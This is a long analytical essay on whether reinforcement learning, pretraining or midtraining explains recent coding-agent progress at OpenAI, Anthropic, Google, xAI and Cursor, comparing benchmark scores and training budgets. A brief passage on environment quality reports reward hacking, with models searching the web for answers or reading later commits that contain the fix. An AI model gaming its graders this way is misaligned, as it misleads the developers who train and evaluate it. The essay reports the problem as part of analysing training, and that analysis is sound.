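Midtraining is also hard to separate from RL because its data can come from earlier RL runs. Kourabi and Patel report that, to develop ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of popular websites for agents to practice on, which outside companies build for about $20,000 each. OpenAI can reuse both the copies and the logs of agents' past attempts to train later models. Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI pools data from its different projects for midtraining, and that this improves its models across the board.

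Suppose o3 learned through RL to track down a certain kind of bug, and OpenAI put its successful attempts into the midtraining data for GPT-5. GPT-5 could then find such bugs before its own RL began. Someone comparing GPT-5 before and after RL would attribute the skill to midtraining, although o3 had learned it through RL. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o would show the full gain, but not how much came from RL and how much from imitation.

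If the shared-base claim is true, it is good evidence that something after pretraining caused the gains. It is much weaker evidence that RL "alone" caused them, mainly because the same article also describes midtraining.

### Whether GPT-5.2 had a new base

Kourabi and Patel published their claim on January 6, 2026, almost four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. "The GPT-5 series" would normally include that model, but press reports suggest it had a different base model.

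Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains*, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues about a new language model code-named Garlic. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model* adds that Garlic incorporated bug fixes from the pretraining of another model, Shallotpeat. eWeek expected OpenAI to release Garlic as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, identified Garlic as GPT-5.2 and quoted an OpenAI executive saying the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months."

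If both reports are right, GPT-5.1 was probably the last model on the shared base. This also fits Kourabi and Patel's remark that OpenAI had by then fixed its pretraining problems, since OpenAI would have little use for those fixes unless it was pretraining a new model. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 still holds because both models came before the change, but gains from GPT-5.2 onwards can't count as gains on an unchanged base.

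### How much computation went into RL

The first reasoning models gained a lot from a small amount of RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made it worthwhile to expand post-training. An earlier Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL stage of its reasoning model R1. Leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model.

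In June 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, Patel and Kourabi still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. In their account, o3 differed from earlier models in the kind of RL as well as the amount. In most public RL environments at the time, the model gave one answer to one problem. In o3's environments, it could make several tool calls, such as searching the web and then running a calculation on what it found. The developers also had to choose problems hard enough that the model needed the tools, because otherwise it could learn to ignore them. Coding agents also work through repeated tool calls, so this training may be one reason o3 improved so much on METR's tasks. However, this account of o3's training is SemiAnalysis's reconstruction, not OpenAI's own description.

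RL initially used so little compute that developers could scale it up quickly without adding much to the total. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1. Tripling post-training then raises the total from 101 to 103, or about 2%. Once post-training also uses 100 units, tripling it doubles the total from 200 to 400. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could expand this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected that such growth could not continue for much more than a year.

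If that is right, some of the progress between o1 and GPT-5 was a one-time benefit of expanding a stage that companies had neglected. RL could have caused most of the gain in those months and still contribute less per dollar later.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding. The comparison is useful because GPT-4.5 probably had more pretraining, while GPT-5 had more post-training.

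Epoch AI explains the difference with rough costs. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on conventional post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer could get equal performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI bases this tenfold saving in pretraining on limited data and warns that it varies between benchmarks, so these are not estimates of what either model cost.

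OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably did not do so for GPT-5. A larger model takes more time and computation to run in RL environments, which slows every experiment. Good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Anthropic's models had also been consistently better at coding, which put OpenAI under pressure to respond. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Transformer describes as a smaller model.

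The comparison is good evidence that more pretraining was not enough to produce the best coding model, and that post-training could make up for less pretraining. It doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because GPT-5 also had training data covering another year and could reason for longer at run time. Epoch AI also points out that a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI distilled GPT-4.5 into GPT-5 this way, some of the benefit of GPT-4.5's pretraining would have carried over.

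The figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Finding out how to do RL well may have taken much more computation than the successful run.

### OpenAI's separate coding models

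For a time, OpenAI trained separate models for Codex. Its model list for developers describes one of them, codex-mini-latest, as a fine-tuned version of the reasoning model o4-mini for use in the command-line version of Codex. So OpenAI made at least this coding model by further training an existing one. "Fine-tuned" could mean training to imitate chosen examples, RL or both.

Comparing a specialised model like this with its parent is cleaner than comparing two flagship models a year apart, because the specialised model inherits everything its parent learned in pretraining, midtraining and general RL. If both models work in the same harness with the same token budget, any difference in their scores comes from the last round of training. But a small difference would not mean that RL mattered little, because the parent might already have received most of the useful RL.

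OpenAI has since stopped making separate coding models. Romain Huet of OpenAI said the company had merged Codex and the main model into a single system from GPT-5.4 onwards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Outsiders can therefore no longer compare a main model with its coding version. Comparisons across generations are also harder because OpenAI has reportedly done new pretraining.

### GPT-5.5 and the return to larger pretraining

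OpenAI released GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, in April 2026. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, call it OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5, and add in passing that Garlic "doesn't count." The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes the stronger claim in its title, but names no source for it. The two accounts differ on GPT-5.2 (Garlic). If Garlic was a new pretraining run of about the same size as the old one, GPT-5.5 could be the first larger run since GPT-4.5 but not the first new one.

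OpenAI's launch statements were less specific. Co-founder Greg Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence" in a briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes training on NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems but does not mention a new base model.

The launch post includes scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same tests, with both models on a very high reasoning setting. The last column below shows the fraction by which the failure rate fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

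| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 82.7% | 31% |
| Expert-SWE (long coding tasks) | 68.5% | 73.1% | 15% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repository issues) | 57.7% | 58.6% | 2% |
| MRCR (retrieval from 512,000 to 1 million tokens) | 36.6% | 74.0% | 59% |

Of these benchmarks, OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE is the closest to long-horizon work, with tasks that the company estimates would take people a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points on it, a useful improvement but not an obvious break with what came before. It barely improved on SWE-Bench Pro, where its score of 58.6% remained below Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3%.

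The largest gains came on very long inputs. These should help agents that must track a long working history, but part of the improvement is unavailable in Codex, where GPT-5.5 can read at most 400,000 tokens at once. On inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, its retrieval score rose less, from 79.3% to 87.5%. Better handling of long inputs also does not require new pretraining, since NVIDIA's engineers repaired that ability in Nemotron 3.5 Super with 9 billion tokens of additional training.

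GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on all three coding benchmarks, so longer reasoning doesn't explain its higher scores. It may still have used more computation per token. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's price per token was double GPT-5.4's, which would fit a larger model, although companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

People who used the model noticed a bigger change than the coding scores suggest. Kan and colleagues write that nearly all of SemiAnalysis's engineers had used only Claude for coding, and that most now alternated between Claude and Codex. They found Codex better at hard, narrowly defined problems and Claude better at working out what a user wanted. Michael Truell, the head of Cursor, said in OpenAI's launch post that GPT-5.5 stayed on task for significantly longer without stopping early. These are informed opinions, but OpenAI published Truell's comment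 and gave SemiAnalysis early access.

None of this establishes that coding progress sped up with the new base model. Showing that would take several releases before and after the change, all tested with the same tasks, harness and reasoning settings, and the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is only one comparison. RL may also have changed at the same time. OpenAI and NVIDIA had said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, and Kan and colleagues claim that the training on that cluster was RL only. If they are right, the new pretraining and a large RL effort arrived in the same release.

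### The GPT-6 generation

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that by then OpenAI would have many more chips and could no longer expand post-training with little extra computation. It acknowledged that shortages of good pretraining data or RL environments could hinder this.

Knowledge cut-offs show only that OpenAI has kept adding recent data. OpenAI's *Models* lists cut-offs of April 30, 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, May 18 for GPT-6 Luna, and June 1 for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about four months after its cut-off, compared with about ten months for GPT-5.

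Four months would be a short time to pretrain a large model from scratch, train it with RL and test it for safety, so the newest text probably entered late in Astra's training, perhaps through midtraining. But OpenAI could have added that text to a new pretrained model or to an updated version of the one behind GPT-5.5, and the cut-off would be the same either way.

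## Anthropic, Google and xAI: base models and reinforcement learning scaled together

SemiAnalysis claims that several OpenAI models shared a base, so outsiders can argue that OpenAI's base model stayed fixed for a year and a half. Anthropic, Google and xAI, however, have usually changed their base models, data and RL together. The closest to an exception is Grok 4, for which xAI greatly expanded RL and apparently kept pretraining at about the same size.

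### Three companies in one harness

The evaluation company Vals AI has tested models from all three on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts checked. For nearly all its runs it uses the same minimal harness, which gives the model a single tool, a command line. The model has to find the relevant code, edit it and produce a patch, and unit tests then decide whether the patch works. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) includes these results, all from the minimal harness:

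| Model | All 500 tasks | The 42 tasks of 1–4 hours | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 14% | 0.69 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 43% | 1.22 million |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 17% | 1.10 million |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.4% | 38% | 0.81 million |
| Grok 4.5 | 86.6% | 74% | 0.75 million |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 93% | 0.97 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 31% | 1.36 million |
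| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 40% | 1.04 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 43% | 1.20 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 74% | 1.61 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 93% | 0.72 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 90% | 1.09 million |

Leaked answers might explain some of the differences between these rows, but a better harness can't. The tasks are also short. A person would need less than an hour for 455 of them and more than four hours for only three, so the 42 in the third column are the closest the test comes to long-horizon work. Vals AI stopped running new models once the scores had saturated, and the seven models that reached 95% or more are too close together to rank.

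### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's score rose from 76.4% with Opus 4.5 to 97.0% with Opus 5, and the number of longer tasks solved rose from 17 to 38 out of 42. The number of tokens per task barely changed, so neither the harness nor a longer working history explains the gain. The remaining explanations are better training, a larger model that does more computation per token, or leaked answers.

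Prices are weak evidence of model size. Dividing Vals AI's cost per task by its token counts gives about $1.00 per million tokens for Opus 4.5, $1.20 for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and $2.80 for Fable 5. If price follows size, Fable 5 is much larger than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 matched Fable 5 while being no larger than Opus 4.8. That would suggest that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 because of training rather than size. But a task that needs more writing and less reading costs more per token on the same model, and companies don't have to charge by size. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, for example, describes a model with a larger base than its predecessor's and the same price. Anthropic could also have trained Opus 5 on Fable 5's outputs, in which case the larger model would account for some of the improvement.

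The evidence is thinner for the start of the series. The idea that Anthropic used RL on code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 rests on outsiders' guesses from how the model behaved. In an interview that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected synthetic data and advances in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, to keep progress going. According to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute, he also guessed that a training run then cost about a billion dollars and that one in 2026 might cost more than ten billion. He was forecasting growth in data, reasoning and total computation together, so his remarks aren't evidence for any one of them over the others as the cause of Claude's improvement.

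METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the company's recent acceleration. That does not settle the question either, because training computation was already growing and could have produced much of the underlying progress.

### The market for environments

According to a September 2025 report in The Information, Anthropic had talked about putting more than $1 billion into RL environments over the next year. ForkLog, a news site, reports a similar figure of "up to" $1 billion as a rumour. It also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion in 2030.

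Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer of reinforcement learning environments. They count more than 35 companies selling them and think Anthropic works with over a dozen. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer, offers exclusive contracts and sometimes advises on building the product. They suspect that it wants many competing vendors so that prices fall, partly at the expense of the vendors' investors. They say OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall.

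The interviews that Barber and Denain conducted give a sense of prices:

- Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare.
- A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, many times the price of a simple website copy.
- Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.
- Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

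An employee at one environment startup estimated that customers asked for environments to use in RL 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. That fits the interviewees' view that RL is the main use of these environments.

Coding environments are in the greatest demand, according to Kourabi and Patel, and the public project SWE-rebench shows why usable ones are scarce. Its pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests from public repositories and keeps those that resolve a clearly described problem and come with tests. A language model then reads each repository's files and writes instructions for installing the software. The pipeline runs the tests in a container before and after applying the human-written fix. At least one test must fail beforehand, every failing test must pass afterwards, and the fix must not break any test that already passed. The result is 21,336 tasks, fewer than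 5% of the original pull requests.

Private repositories offer a way around this shortage. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are acquiring defunct startups to turn their code into environments. Buyers also want environments that resemble a programmer's daily work. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving from single bugs with tests towards setups that include GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor. Another thought the market would move towards long-horizon tasks. Such work is harder to grade because solutions that pass the same unit tests can differ greatly in engineering quality.

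### Why a cheap task can be expensive

A company training a model also pays for the computing power the model uses to attempt each task. Mechanize, a startup that sells software-engineering environments, estimates this at about $2,400 per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

If Anthropic spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 tasks and, at Mechanize's rate, need another $1.2 billion of computation to train on them. At $200 each, it would get 5 million tasks, and training on them would cost $12 billion. A $200 task with a broken grader therefore wastes far more than $200. Barber and Denain draw the same conclusion from Mechanize's estimate, though Mechanize has an interest in persuading customers that expensive tasks are worth buying.

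Quality was also the main worry in their interviews. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important property of a task. A model may search the web for the solution, or look up later commits in the repository that already contain the fix. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. A lab researcher complained that many environments were useless because people had used AI to build buggy copies of websites.

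### What the spending can show

Anthropic's reported plans are good evidence that its managers expected environments to be worth the money. Their judgement deserves some weight because they had results from their own experiments, which outsiders have not seen. But companies set budgets before anyone knows what the purchases will achieve, and The Information reported only discussions about spending.

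The dates also limit the argument, because a budget for the year from September 2025 can't explain how good Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in June 2024. It probably explains little of the performance of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the report. The later Opus models fit the timing better, but Anthropic presumably worked on their other ingredients during the same year.

A dollar also doesn't buy the same amount of training at every company. A company that pays four times as much for an exclusive task gets the same task, and the extra money only keeps it from rivals. Google already owns spreadsheet, document and email products that other laboratories pay vendors to imitate. Laboratories also build environments in-house, so a company could train on a great many environments while spending little on the market. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently moved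 substantially more of this work in-house.

Labs spend much less on environments than on computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computation in 2026, and they expect Anthropic, though smaller, to also spend far more on computation than on environments. But the environments' share of the budget doesn't show how much they contribute. The graders control which attempts RL reinforces, so a comparatively cheap set of tasks can determine whether billions of dollars of computation teach a model anything useful.

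### Gemini 3 and the case for pretraining

Google publicly gave pretraining more credit than SemiAnalysis did in its account of OpenAI. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed the improvement to better pretraining and better post-training in a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025). He described a "drastic jump" in pretraining and said the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen. He also wrote that post-training still had a lot of room for progress.

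"Better pretraining" could mean a larger model, more data, cleaner data or a more efficient method. Outsiders disagreed about whether the post meant a larger model. Kellogg took Gemini 3 to be much larger. One argument in the same thread is that among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, larger ones score higher for accuracy on one test, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was very high. This evidence is indirect, since better data could also raise accuracy without a larger model. The investor Tunguz wrote, without giving a source, that Gemini 3 had the same number of parameters as Gemini 2.5, one trillion, and that the gains therefore came from elsewhere.

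Kourabi and Patel estimate that when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had used less than 5% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining. They think Google used more to post-train Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. These are analysts' estimates, as is their claim about OpenAI's base model.

If the estimates are roughly right, Gemini 3 Pro is evidence against the view that heavy RL is the only route to a good coding agent. It came out in the same month as Claude Opus 4.5, whose maker, Anthropic, is the most prominent buyer of environments. Both models scored 76.4% in Vals AI's test, and on the 42 longer tasks, Gemini solved 18 and Claude 17. Google seems to have reached the same level with a different approach to training, perhaps with better pretraining making up for less post-training. It may also have got more out of its post-training per unit of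 computation, or trained on high-quality trajectories from other models. SemiAnalysis's percentage wouldn't reflect either of these.

The comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is harder to interpret, because the newer model scored 22 points higher and also used 1.8 times as many tokens per task. But more tokens don't reliably produce such gains. Across four later versions of Google's smaller Flash model, from 3.5 to 3.8, usage in the same test rose from 1.4 million to 5.9 million tokens per task, while the score rose only from 78.8% to 80.0%.

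### Grok 4 as a test of RL compute

xAI's *Grok 4* (July 2025) made the strongest claim about RL that any large laboratory had made by then, describing an RL run "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The run used over ten times as much computation as before, and new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as efficient. The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* puts the run at ten times the RL computation of Grok 3.

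Total training compute probably grew much less than tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, although some coverage, such as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, applied the tenfold figure to all the processing power used in training. A slide in xAI's launch presentation reportedly showed equal pretraining for the two models. If each took 100 units of pretraining, and RL took 10 units for Grok 3 and 100 for Grok 4, the total would rise from 110 to 200. That is slightly less than double, and all of the increase would come from RL.

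This makes Grok 4 a test of whether RL compute is enough by itself. If it were, Grok 4 should have been far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose post-training used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. At these ratios, Google would have used as much RL compute as xAI only if its pretraining run was at least 20 times as large. In Vals AI's harness, Grok 4 scored 57.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.4%. The gap is 17 tasks out of 500, small enough to be chance, and Grok 4 used 60% more tokens per task. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 69.0% with about half as many tokens as Grok 4.

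Grok 4 did better on METR's tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists a 50% time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. These are METR's original values, from before it revised its task set. Grok 4 had the longest measured horizon of any model for about a month. Its 18-minute lead over o3 was within the uncertainty of such estimates, but Grok 4 was clearly not a weak agent.

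The RL run also seems to have worked on the things xAI trained for. Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, nearly double Claude Opus 4's score. In a simulation of running a vending-machine business, it finished with more than twice Opus 4's net worth. xAI had extended its automatically checkable training data from mostly mathematics and code to many other subjects, and had trained the model to use a code interpreter and a web browser. It did not describe training on whole code repositories. The scores it published included results for competitive programming, where a model writes a short program for a self-contained puzzle, but none for repository work.

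A mismatch between the training tasks and the test would explain Grok 4's record fairly well, because RL on puzzles with checkable answers gives a model little practice at finding its way around someone else's code. A weaker base model or poorly made tasks would also explain it. The result is evidence against the idea that RL compute is sufficient regardless of how it is used. It is much weaker evidence about how much RL contributed. The informative comparison would be between Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the same repository tasks, but Vals AI lists no score for Grok 3.

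A small model that xAI released in August 2025, grok-code-fast-1, fits the mismatch explanation. Verdict quotes the company as saying it built the model from scratch, with a new architecture, a pretraining corpus rich in programming content and post-training data modelled on real pull requests. The Decoder's *X.AI just launched its first code model named Grok Code Fast 1* reports that it scored 70.8% on SWE-bench. That is 13 points above Grok 4's score in Vals AI's test, and the new model cost a fifteenth as much as Grok 4 per input token. xAI measured the 70.8% itself, and a more favourable harness could account for some of the gap. The company also changed the pretraining and post-training data together, so the better score could have come from either.

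### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7

A year after Grok 4, xAI had become SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had also acquired Cursor and that the two trained the next models together. Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, scored 86.6% in Vals AI's test and used about a third fewer tokens than Grok 4. Its success rate on the 42 longer tasks was 74%, compared with 17% for Grok 4.

SpaceXAI centred Grok 4.5's RL on software work. *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in multi-step software engineering and other technical fields, graded by programs and by models. A single rollout could run for many hours. To avoid leaving other GPUs idle, the company trained asynchronously, updating the model's weights while long attempts were still in progress.

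Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* also describes how the developers made the tasks. An engineer specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor claims that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Many of the problems had to be hard enough that leading models failed at them.

Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence for RL on suitable environments than these facts alone suggest, because its training also included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, which recorded how developers and agents work with codebases and tools. Much of that data is similar to the agent trajectories NVIDIA's team used in midtraining. SpaceXAI also says it invested heavily in removing duplicates, scoring the quality of documents and selecting data by subject. Training on all this might have produced a much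 better coding agent with no change in RL.

The Cursor data also caused a measurement problem. Cursor found that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark. Cursor left that benchmark out of its announcement. Few companies disclose leaks like this, and an outsider could not have detected it.

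Grok 4.6 followed in August 2026. SpaceXAI says its supplemental training run was longer than Grok 4.5's and used curated model-generated data for reasoning and technical concepts, along with high-quality engineering data. Grok 4.6 scored 65.2% on DeepSWE 1.1, up from 53% for Grok 4.5, so leaked SWE-bench answers probably don't explain all of the improvement in Vals AI's test.

Cursor says Grok 4.7 was trained from a new, larger base model with a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures multi-hour command-line work, it scored 37.6%, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Part of that gain may come from run-time computation, because Cursor tested Grok 4.7 at extra-high effort and Grok 4.6 at high effort. With both models at high effort, the DeepSWE score rose less, from 65.2% to 71.0%.

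Grok 4.7 also improved outside coding, from 48.5% to 56.7% on a clinical reasoning benchmark and from 15.8% to 19.6% on legal work. We'd expect gains this broad from a larger base model, but also from RL on varied professional tasks, which Cursor had already used for Grok 4.5. To separate the two effects, the developers would have to run the new RL on the old base model, or the old RL on the new one.

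## Cursor's Composer models: midtraining and reinforcement learning on a known base model

Before it worked on Grok, Cursor trained its own coding models, called Composer, and its researchers published their methods in unusual detail. Composer 2 is especially useful here because it started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore test the base model, which they can't do with the pretrained models behind GPT-5 or Claude.

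| Model | Release | Starting model | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | late 2025 | undisclosed | RL in many development environments |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | same as Composer 1 | 20 times as much RL, written-out reasoning |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | new starting model, midtraining on code, RL |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 25 times as many synthetic tasks, feedback on single steps |

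### The starting point

Cursor did not name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. Moonshot soon confirmed that Cursor had built on its model, and mentioned Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as had gone into Kimi K2.5. This split is far from the 100-to-1 ratio in favour of pretraining that Epoch AI estimated for the period before September 2024. Robinson's figure combines midtraining and RL, so it doesn't show how much computation Cursor used for RL.

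Cursor's researchers considered two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. They compared all three on coding facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, on reconstructing a file after a long series of edits, and on predicting Cursor's private code. The last test adds up a penalty for every token $x_t$ in the code:

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence adds about 0.1, and one made with 10% confidence adds about 2.3.

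| Model | Coding facts (higher is better) | File reconstruction error (lower is better) | Prediction penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

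The researchers deliberately ignored the models' scores as coding agents. RL can change a model's agentic abilities so drastically that they had found these scores less useful for predicting the final result. They chose Kimi K2.5 even though it scored 36.0 on CursorBench, Cursor's own agent benchmark, and GLM-5 scored 42.7. Their choice shows that people with access to the experiments expected the starting model to supply knowledge and RL to supply much of the skill at working as an agent. They published no full training run on either alternative, so we can't tell whether they picked the best model.

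### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor first midtrained the model on a data mixture that emphasised code. Most of this training used sequences of about 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter stage at 256,000 tokens and a brief round of SFT on coding tasks. Long sequences take more compute to process, so it makes sense to teach most of the coding knowledge on shorter ones before training the model to handle the long histories that an agent builds up.

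Cursor ran RL in a close copy of its product. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, with a codebase and, where needed, a browser. A second deployment of Cursor's servers supplied the same tools customers have, including one that searches code by meaning. Cursor deliberately changed a few things, such as making stricter checks on the arguments the model passed to its tools. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor rewarded the model for brief, elegant output as well as for success.

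Cursor used each prompt only once, so the model couldn't gain by memorising answers. Later in training, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, because the model learns nothing from a task that every rollout in a group solves.

The training was also asynchronous, as it later was for Grok 4.5. If seven rollouts finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, waiting for all eight would leave much of the hardware idle for 110 minutes. Without waiting, though, some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one they help to train. To limit this, Cursor sent new weights after every training step to the machines running the agent. It sent only the changes, a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters.

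Kimi K2.5's mixture-of-experts design caused a further problem. In this design, each token passes through only some of the model's subnetworks, or experts. Composer 2 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Tiny numerical differences could make the training software select different experts from the ones that had produced a rollout, and it would then miscalculate how likely the model had been to take each action. Cursor recorded the original selections and made the training software reuse nearly all of them.

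Another fault was in the arithmetic. With one low-precision number format, a faster, approximate method of division made RL training fail after roughly a hundred steps. Claims about RL computation need care because two companies could use the same amount and get very different results depending on details like these.

### How much Composer 2 gained

Cursor tested Composer 2 and several other models in its own harness. Where two scores appear below, the first is Cursor's measurement and the second is the model developer's reported score. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, whose first score is from the benchmark's official leaderboard and was obtained with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code.

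| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

The Kimi K2.5 scores are for the model as Moonshot released it, which was already a capable agent. Composer 2's lead is therefore a gain over a finished model, and the total gain from all post-training would be larger.

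The size of that lead depends heavily on which Kimi score we use:

| Benchmark | Composer 2's lead in Cursor's harness | Lead over Moonshot's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 25.3 points | no such figure |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 14.4 points | 10.9 points |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug reports in several programming languages, Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 nearly disappears if we use Moonshot's score for Kimi K2.5 instead of Cursor's. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's test. GLM-5 scored 6.4 points lower than its developer's figure, but Opus 4.6 scored only 2.0 points lower. Perhaps the two open models performed worse in an unfamiliar harness, while Composer 2 was trained in it throughout RL. Moonshot may also have used better prompts or allowed more computation. Either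 way, this benchmark is weak evidence that Composer 2 is much better than Kimi K2.5 at fixing bugs. The Terminal-Bench gain is more convincing, because most of it remains when we use Moonshot's figure.

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real work sessions. The requests are short and ambiguous, and solutions can require changing hundreds of lines. In one task, a user complains that some chat responses repeat a growing fragment of text and asks how common this is. The agent has to define the fault, then write a program that detects it in 954 files without counting normal output. Vague requests like this are closer to everyday programming than most public benchmark tasks, and because the tasks are private, they are less likely to have leaked to other companies.

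But CursorBench probably also favours models that Cursor trained. In Cursor's harness, Composer 1.5 and the original Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of each other on both public benchmarks, but Composer 1.5 was 8.2 points ahead on CursorBench. If Composer 2 got a similar advantage from familiarity with Cursor's kind of task, that would account for about a third of its 25.3-point gain. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor also used CursorBench to evaluate the model during training. The team could therefore have favoured training choices that happened to suit the benchmark.

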